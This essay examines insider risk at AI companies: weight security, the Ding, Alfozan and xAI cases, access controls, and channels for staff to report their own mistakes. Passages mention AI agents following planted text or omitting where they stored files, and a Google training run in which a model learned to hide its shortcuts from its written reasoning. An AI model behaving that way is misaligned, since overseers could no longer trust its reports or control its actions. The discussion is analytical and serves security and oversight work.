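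Exclusions let investigators pursue a thief who has filed a report, but they work best when the reporter can tell in advance whether they apply. A pilot knows whether there was a crash, but the engineer would find it harder to tell whether an exclusion for "serious security incidents" applied to her, because any copy of the weights outside the boundary might qualify. An exclusion for deliberate theft would be clearer to her, although the company would still have to decide whether to believe her.

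The deadline for reporting a mistake has to depend on how quickly the harm grows. NASA can wait ten days for a report because the flight is over, but an exposed checkpoint becomes more dangerous every hour, so the company would want to hear within hours of the engineer discovering her mistake. If the deadline were counted from the transfer, she would be penalized for the night she slept before she knew about the mistake.

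The biggest difference is that a company investigating its own staff owns the weights, employs the engineer, runs the investigation and decides her punishment. It also cannot keep her report from its security team the way NASA keeps a pilot's name from the FAA. It can still limit what the team does with her report and let someone outside the security office check that the team complies.

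## How AI companies guard against their own staff

An employee who copied an AI company's model weights could give a rival or a foreign government a finished model without the cost of training it. Employees also know trade secrets, such as how the company designs its chips and data centers, that would help a competitor build its own models. Companies also worry about sabotage, such as someone spoiling a training run or tampering with safety tests so that a dangerous model passes.

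Sabotage, like theft, can be hard to tell from a mistake, because a careless change to training code can do as much damage as a deliberate one. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, and it later sued the intern. A colleague who accidentally broke a training run soon afterward would have had a new reason to hesitate before admitting it.

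### Three public cases

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, has gone furthest in court. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and prosecutors later added more charges. They said Ding began taking files three years after he joined, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files ran to thousands of pages and described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, but the conviction was later partially overturned, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

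In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the jury's espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the convictions for stealing from Google but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Ding received 12 months in prison and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

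According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, and he told an investigator that he had saved the files as a record of his own work. He then signed a statement that he had deleted them. Within weeks, prosecutors alleged, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup, and it found hundreds of earlier uploads. Ding gave his explanation only after Google asked for one, but an investigator who remembers the case may still find it harder to believe the next person who says an upload was harmless.

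The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. OpenAI found the device on September 30, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin in January, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. OpenAI fired him and said in a statement, reprinted in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026), that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

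The arguments over bail have mostly concerned his ties to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors pointed to one-way tickets there and frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave with his family, and that he was weeks away from US citizenship. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept him in jail, but on November 24 agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

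Alfozan's lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors answered that nobody should presume the investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They asked the court the next day to send him back to jail, and a hearing was set for December 3. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that investigators say they have found dozens of meeting recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets.

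Hiding a recorder behind a television is a deliberate act, so if the allegation is true, this case is much less ambiguous than a midnight transfer. Its effect on other employees is harder to judge. Many people who work at AI companies come from abroad, visit their families there and know officials or investors in their home countries. If they see a colleague's plane tickets used as evidence, they may expect investigators to treat their own travel the same way. The scientists of Chinese descent who gave up federal grants for fear of making mistakes on forms had a similar worry.

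In the third case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, of taking trade secrets. It sued both Li and OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" rather than to misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed it again in June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

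The June dismissal was final in Lin's court, and OpenAI says Li never worked there, according to Konduparty (2026). Lin's ruling cleared OpenAI but did not decide whether Li took anything. Lin's comment about the eight employees would also apply to a security team that treats a cluster of resignations as a sign of theft.

None of the three cases involves a proven theft of model weights, but a company might not notice such a theft or might choose not to publicize it.

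### Limits on what anyone can do

AI companies began to describe their defenses against insiders in more detail around 2024. That year, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop insiders and criminal gangs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make a theft a top priority.

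Nevo and colleagues advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up insider threat programs. The first two measures don't require anyone to decide which employees look suspicious, and they would have helped with the engineer's checkpoint. If her team could have tested the weights without making its own copies, she would have had no copy to send to the wrong place.

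Several AI companies have published rules that limit their own staff's access to models. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that more than one person must approve access to stored weights and that permissions for sensitive resources expire. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had also divided projects into compartments, which staff called "tents", and blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a level of security at which nobody outside the core research team could open a model's raw weights on their own. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would allow only a core research team to access a model it rated high-risk.

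Anthropic announced stricter protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It began requiring two people to authorize access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. A speed limit works because weights are very large. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If an engineer started that transfer at 11 p.m. under the slower limit, less than half of the data would have left by 8 the next morning, and she could still stop it herself.

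These protections had a significant gap. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to deal with basic insider risk, which it defined as risk from employees without access to the systems that process weights. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The engineer copies checkpoints as part of her job, so the standard would not have covered a thief in her position either. Anthropic was unusually clear about this limit, whereas companies that only list their controls leave readers to guess which insiders those controls could stop.

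*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that, after Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees at AI companies can access. Such limits hurt research, since people who can't see each other's work are slower to spot its flaws. They can also make it harder to ask for help, because an engineer who makes a mistake on restricted work may not be allowed to describe it to the colleague who would know how to fix it.

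Requiring two people to approve a transfer also has mixed effects on reporting. The second person may notice a wrong destination, and if both miss it, either can report it later. But both are then to blame, so each has a reason to protect the other. An approver who signs off on 40 transfers a day is unlikely to check any of them carefully, and may not want to explain that to security staff.

A company that limits access should expect fewer self-reports, because its staff will have fewer mistakes to report. A fall in reports after new controls therefore does not by itself mean that the controls have made staff afraid to report mistakes.

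### Attention to particular people

Other measures require the company to judge individuals, starting with vetting. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had stepped up their screening of staff and recruits over concerns about Chinese espionage. Companies also hire insider risk investigators. OpenAI advertised for one in 2024, with duties that included analyzing unusual activity and working with other departments to deal with internal threats. The job resembles that of an analyst in a federal hub, although an AI company without classified contracts can set most of its own rules within the law.

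OpenAI also used AI to investigate the Alfozan case. It said in a statement that it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. Information Age reported that security cameras had filmed Alfozan in the room. OpenAI did not describe what the models contributed or whether their output first pointed to anyone else, so the case is weak evidence of how reliable such investigations are.

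AI could make inquiries fairer or more intrusive. Within minutes, a model could find the engineer's old setting, check its date and look for the same setting on other machines, before anyone suspected her. It could just as quickly combine her messages, travel and late hours into a convincing account of a theft. Reading one person's files used to take an investigator days, which discouraged companies from doing it without a good reason. Once a model can read everyone's files overnight, only company rules and the law will discourage such searches.

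The same measure can restrict everyone or single somebody out, depending on how the company uses it:

| Measure | Applied to everyone | Applied to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Staff see only the projects they work on | A manager removes someone whose loyalty seems doubtful |
| Two-person approval | Every copy of the weights needs a second approver | Only one engineer's copies need a second approver |
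| Access logs | The system records every transfer | An investigator searches the records by name |
| Vetting | Everyone who handles weights passes the same checks | Staff from certain countries face extra questions |
| AI-assisted analysis | A model looks for faulty settings on all machines | A model reads one employee's messages for signs of disloyalty |

Limits that apply to everyone seem less likely to silence people than inquiries into individuals. When a system blocks the engineer's transfer, it blocks the same transfer for all her colleagues, so the reason for the block reveals nothing about her character. If the block fails, she can report a fault in the system along with her own mistake. An inquiry into her, however, examines her character and motives. Nobody appears to have compared how these two approaches affect self-reports at an AI company. The nearest evidence is Ravid and colleagues'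 finding that employees' attitudes to monitoring depend partly on its purpose.

Access limits that apply to all staff can still feel personal to someone who loses access after reporting a mistake. When an engineer reports that she sent data to the wrong place, the company may need to suspend her access for a few hours while it checks whether an outsider has her password. If the suspension lasts for months, her colleagues will see it as a punishment, even if the company doesn't call it one. Suspensions would discourage reporting less if they had a fixed time limit and followed every misdirected transfer, whether or not the person reported it.

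Advocates of close monitoring can fairly object that limits on access don't constrain everyone. Somebody must be able to change the system that enforces them, and engineers who train a model need some way to work with its weights. Ding, for example, had legitimate access to Google's systems. A company may decide that it also needs to monitor individuals in the small group with exceptional access. It can then tell those employees which jobs carry the extra monitoring, so they know it isn't a response to something they did.

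### When an AI agent uses an employee's account

AI agents make all of these measures harder to apply. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, opening files and using other software, often for hours without supervision. If the engineer tells an agent to set up her test and goes home, the agent may copy the checkpoint using her account, and the log will show the same account as if she had typed the command herself.

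Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional security controls are inadequate for software that can improvise while using legitimate credentials. His main example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He attributes the intrusion to OpenAI and describes it as accidental. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, took a harsher view. In August he began an investigation by subpoenaing OpenAI over what he called the hacking of Hugging Face, and alleged a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

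An accident of this kind can look like an attack to the affected organization, because its security staff see the unauthorized access but not the instructions that led to it. The company that runs the agent has more explanations to consider than before. An employee may have given the agent a careless or malicious instruction. The agent may have chosen a harmful way to carry out a reasonable instruction, or followed text that an outsider had planted in a document it read. The company can't tell which of these happened from a record that names only the employee.

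Agents also make some familiar warning signs less useful. They work all night and handle far more files than a person does, so a large transfer at midnight may be routine. Suppose 1,000 engineers each leave five agents running overnight, and one agent session in 10,000 sends a file to the wrong place. The company would have a stray transfer about every two nights, or roughly 180 a year, without any employee typing a wrong command. Thefts would make up an even smaller share of stray transfers, and an analyst who assumed the person named in the log was responsible would usually be wrong.

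Companies can fix part of this by giving each agent its own identity. The log would then record which agent made the transfer, which employee started it, and the agent's instruction and permissions. Schuett recommends giving agents only the access a task requires and monitoring how they use it. If the engineer's agent had been able to write only to approved storage, an old setting would have produced an error message instead of a stray checkpoint.

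But keeping better records of what agents do also means recording more of what staff say to them. To learn whether the engineer or her agent chose the destination, an investigator has to read her instructions, and people tell AI assistants things they have not told anyone else. If she found the checkpoint missing, she might ask the assistant what went wrong before she spoke to a colleague. If security staff read that conversation first, she may lose the chance to report the mistake voluntarily. A company could avoid this by giving her a few hours to report it before treating the conversation as evidence that she knew and kept quiet.

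Even a complete record of a conversation with an AI may not show who was typing. Investigators cite chatbot questions about building a recorder as evidence against Alfozan. The questions came from his wife's account, but investigators allege that he was using it. Employers have the same problem when employees share an agent or leave one running on a colleague's machine.

AI agents could make some employees more willing to report mistakes. Reporting that an agent misplaced a checkpoint is less embarrassing than admitting to having done it oneself, and a colleague is more likely to believe it. But a thief could use the same excuse, so the company would still need the agent's instructions to check it. Employees may also feel that an agent's mistake is not theirs to report, or may never learn of it, because an agent can finish its task and describe the result without mentioning where it put the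 files.

An employee can report an AI agent's mistake only if she knows about it. A daily list of where her agents had stored files would let her spot a wrong destination. If she received the list before an analyst did, she would have the first opportunity to explain. For transfers of model weights, the company would have to send the list to the analyst very soon afterward, and block or reverse the transfer in the meantime.

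## How AI staff can report mistakes

The large AI companies have channels for staff to raise concerns, and a few have published the rules for them. These channels are mainly for reporting what other people or the company did wrong. No AI company appears to have published a promise about how it treats employees who report their own mistakes.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI has published the most about how its staff can raise concerns. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the January 2026 version of OpenAI's rules the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes "mishandling restricted data", and the examples of theft include taking documents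 outside the company's IT system. A breach of OpenAI's own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, but the entry on security has no such condition, so accidentally copying a checkpoint could be misconduct.

Employees may report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, an anonymous hotline or Global Security Investigations. Security is one of several teams that may then lead the inquiry, so its staff could investigate an engineer who reported herself only to her manager. The policy limits her report to people who need to know, but it does not restrict how they use it.

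OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. That would protect the engineer from punishment for reporting, but it may not protect her from punishment for making the copy. Her manager could say that the company would have disciplined her however it had found out.

OpenAI handles AI safety concerns more gently. Compliance reviews them with subject experts, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Its examples of such concerns include weaknesses in data governance and monitoring, so the engineer could plausibly report the old setting this way. But her transfer would still be possible misconduct, and she would have to guess which process her report would trigger.

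The timetable also suits complaints better than emergencies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, so an employee who sends one on Friday afternoon might not hear back until Tuesday. Calling the security team would probably get a faster response, but the employee may be nervous about doing so.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes that other misconduct falls under unpublished policies. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels, an emergency alerting system for incidents involving possible harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting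 safety improvements. The channel for policy breaches might accept the engineer's report if her copy broke the policy's security rules. Anthropic promises confidentiality, but in describing the three channels it does not promise to keep reports from the security team or to be lenient with people who report themselves.

Other companies disclose less. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Google's code of conduct lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta is developing a process for reporting AI risks to its governance staff, chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk. xAI has no public policy, though it has described some protections to the institute. The index mentions no rule at any of these companies that stops security staff from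 using a report, or that covers an employee's own mistakes.

The index shows how little attention self-reports get. None of the 29 criteria it uses to rate whistleblowing policies concerns employees who admit their own errors. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, score ten out of ten for having a standard that "protects honest mistakes", but "mistakes" here means a whistleblower's sincere but wrong belief that somebody broke the rules.

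Staff may also distrust reporting channels whose written policies are sound. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their policies, quotes an employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A rule against firing people who report would do little to reassure an engineer who fears a slower promotion. A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. These are a few anonymous remarks collected by a group that campaigns on the subject, so they don't show how common the distrust is.

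### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written for AI whistleblowers. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for disclosing that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

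Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates on any report they make through it, and a yearly written notice of their rights, according to the text on FindLaw. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes the law for relying on an "unclearly-defined subset of employees" to disclose catastrophic dangers. An engineer who copies checkpoints may not know whether she is in that subset.

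Her mistake may not qualify either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One misplaced checkpoint would rarely meet that definition. The second ground might fit her case better, because large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If the old setting meant the company was not following its framework, her report could disclose a violation.

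The EU's general whistleblower protection law was due to cover violations of the AI Act from August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Some AI-related reports, such as those about information security or personal data, may have qualified for protection before then. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers lists telling workers about whistleblower protection every year as an example of a healthy risk culture. In an appendix to its policy, OpenAI gives only its EU staff a written promise not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized personnel without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

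The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closer to covering the engineer's case. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means, such as a checkpoint outside the boundary. Senator Grassley, who had pressed the FBI over whistleblowers a decade earlier, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

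Even that bill would leave a gap. Suppose the engineer writes that the boundary has a hole and that she sent a checkpoint through it. A whistleblower law might prevent the company from punishing her for exposing the security weakness, but she has also admitted a mistake. These laws forbid an employer to punish someone *because* of a report, so the company could say it was punishing her for the mistake instead. She would then have to prove otherwise.

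Whistleblower law can also reward people for reporting outside the company. The Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation protections in Dodd-Frank, a law on financial misconduct, do not cover employees who report only to their employer. That might be tolerable for fraud, but a regulator cannot close off a storage account, so the company needs to hear about the checkpoint first. The company's own promises therefore matter more to the engineer than most of these laws do.

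### A security memo and a training error

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, for leaking. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets or model weights. He sent the memo to members of the board after a serious security incident, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him that he was fired, rather than just warned, because of the memo.

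OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed many of his claims about its work. Outsiders cannot tell why he was dismissed, because he had both criticized the company's security and shared a document outside it, and either could be the reason. He might be able to claim protection for the memo under OpenAI's 2026 policy, but the policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. AIWI also points out that the policy gives staff no direct route to the board's safety committee if they disagree with how the company handled a concern.

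Aschenbrenner reported the company's weaknesses, not a mistake of his own, so his case is weak evidence about self-reports. But employees decide whether to speak partly based on what they have heard about others, and his colleagues heard two incompatible explanations for his dismissal. To avoid this, a company could have someone outside the dispute decide whether a dismissal was related to a report, and tell staff the result.

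In October 2026, Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that the written reasoning of a model had accidentally been included in a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run. It gave the error as an example of why it does not normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, which came from a small run that was not part of any released model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

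The penalty mostly stopped the model from mentioning shortcuts rather than from taking them, which critics of insider threat programs may find similar to their own argument. The similarity is limited, because training adjusts a model's numbers to raise a score, whereas an engineer has a conscience, colleagues and a career.

The admission shows that a large AI company can publish an embarrassing error with enough detail for others to learn from it. It shows much less about whether individuals at Google report their own mistakes. The company could have published the same account whether the person who misapplied the penalty reported it, a colleague spotted it in the code, or somebody noticed an odd chart. Its leaders also decide what to disclose after they know how bad the damage was, whereas an engineer with a stray checkpoint has to decide whether to report it before she knows.

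### A procedure for the stray checkpoint

The engineer's company could build a procedure for her from existing parts, though some come from other fields and nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Step | Status | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| An on-call storage team takes the report | Emergency contacts are existing practice; a recipient outside security is borrowed from aviation | Share of logged mistakes that staff reported before an alert |
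| The team contains the copy | Existing practice, but a fixed limit on suspending access is untested | Minutes from the report to blocked access |
| A written test decides whether security investigates her | Joint review is borrowed from aviation; the test is untested | Share of reports referred, and how many referrals find wrongdoing |
| Rules limit later use of her report | Borrowed from aviation; untested for model weights | Discipline, promotions and departures among people who reported |
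| The company clears her by a deadline | Deadlines for updates are existing practice; a deadline for clearing someone is untested | Share cleared on time, and days without access |
| She and her colleagues hear what changed | Follow-up is existing practice; anonymous lessons are borrowed from aviation | Days until the repair, and whether reporters would report again |

At 8:45 a.m. she calls the storage team's emergency number. The person on duty records the time and her account in a log that neither of them can alter. Security staff will object that the storage team may be her friends, or may not recognize a thief's cover story. The company can partly answer this objection by telling security immediately that a copy exists and where it is. At this stage security helps protect the weights, and nobody opens a file on the engineer.

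Containment should take minutes. The team blocks outside access to the location and saves the access records before deleting the copy. It asks her not to delete anything herself, which also keeps her from appearing to hide evidence. Because an outsider might have her password, the company suspends her credentials and issues new ones within 24 hours, as it does after every misdirected transfer. Quick action has a real drawback, since it would warn any buyer waiting to download the files, but delaying to catch a buyer who may not exist would leave the weights exposed.

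The company then applies its written test. It opens a security investigation of the engineer only if at least one of these is true:

- the access records show a download that nobody can explain
- somebody changed the setting or created the destination shortly before the transfer, without a work reason
- her account conflicts with the records on an important point
- there are signs that someone else used her credentials

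One person from the storage team and one from security apply the test together. If they disagree, someone from neither team decides. They must not consider her nationality, her travel, the late hour or her earlier self-reports. She passes because the setting is eight months old, the destination is a disused company account and the records show no downloads. If the old account had kept no access records, the company would have to assume the weights might have been taken, but the missing records would be a fault in the account and not evidence against her.

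Security staff can fairly object that a thief will read the test and prepare for it. The company could publish the four conditions without revealing how it checks them, and could pick one in ten cleared reports at random for a fuller inquiry. The random checks would catch few thieves. If the company received 40 reports in a year and one was false, it would have only a 10 percent chance of picking it. The checks would be more useful for showing whether the test regularly misses something, and they would make a fuller inquiry less of an accusation, since some people would face one by chance.

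After that, the company may not use the engineer's report to discipline her, assess her performance or label her a repeat offender. It may still use its logs, much as US aviation regulators can use radar data but not a pilot's report to NASA. These limits do not apply to theft, sabotage or a deliberately false report, and they would not protect someone accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. If investigators find something minor and unrelated, such as a careless expense claim, they do not pursue it.

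The best objection to these limits is that someone who has several "accidents" may be a thief testing the boundary. The company can check for this by counting everyone's stray transfers in the logs, reported or not, so that staff who report their mistakes do not end up with the worst records. A court or regulator might still be able to demand an employee's report, and the company should tell staff so beforehand. It should also put its promise in their employment contracts. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights in the United States, where standard contracts leave managers wide discretion.

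When an employee reports her own mistake, the company gives itself three working days to clear her or tell her that an investigation is open. Extending that deadline requires a senior manager's signature and a reason. OpenAI already promises an update within 30 days, but the update can simply be that the inquiry continues. Because a careful theft takes longer than three days to uncover, the company states in the letter clearing her that it found no evidence of theft and will reopen the matter only if it finds something new. The letter should also give the date on which the company will remove her name from the file, since all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for rules on how long they keep reports.

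Finally, the storage team tells her that it found and corrected the same setting on nine other machines. It also sends other teams a short account without her name, but only after repairing every machine, because security staff may worry that the account will show thieves where the weaknesses are. People on a small team will probably guess who made the mistake, so she should see the account before anyone else does. At the organization that Dekker and Laursen followed, reporting increased mainly because staff saw that their reports made a difference, which is a reason not to skip this step when everyone is busy.

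### Finding out whether it works

In the index, none of the nine companies earned any points for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. AIWI suggests several measures that would also suit reports of mistakes, including how many people who report later leave the company, how satisfied they were with the process, and whether staff know about the channel and trust it. The index also considers it a good result if at least 70 percent of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could also ask whether staff can admit their own mistakes without fear, because the answers may be quite different.

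A company could test whether staff report mistakes by arranging harmless ones, whereas surveys record what people expect to do. For example, it might run a drill in which a faulty setting sends a dummy file to the wrong place, and count how many engineers report it. Because the company arranged the mistakes, it would know exactly how many there were to report.

Drills have drawbacks, though. Suppose 20 of 50 engineers reported the dummy file before the new procedure and 30 of another 50 did so afterward. The reporting rate would have risen by 20 percentage points, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points, so the true improvement could be tiny. A small company could not run enough drills to narrow that interval much. Phishing tests have also left some employees feeling betrayed, and engineers who discovered that their employer had tricked them into a mistake might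 be slower to report a real one. The company could reduce that risk by announcing the drills in advance, keeping no record of who failed to report, and having the storage team run them instead of the security team.
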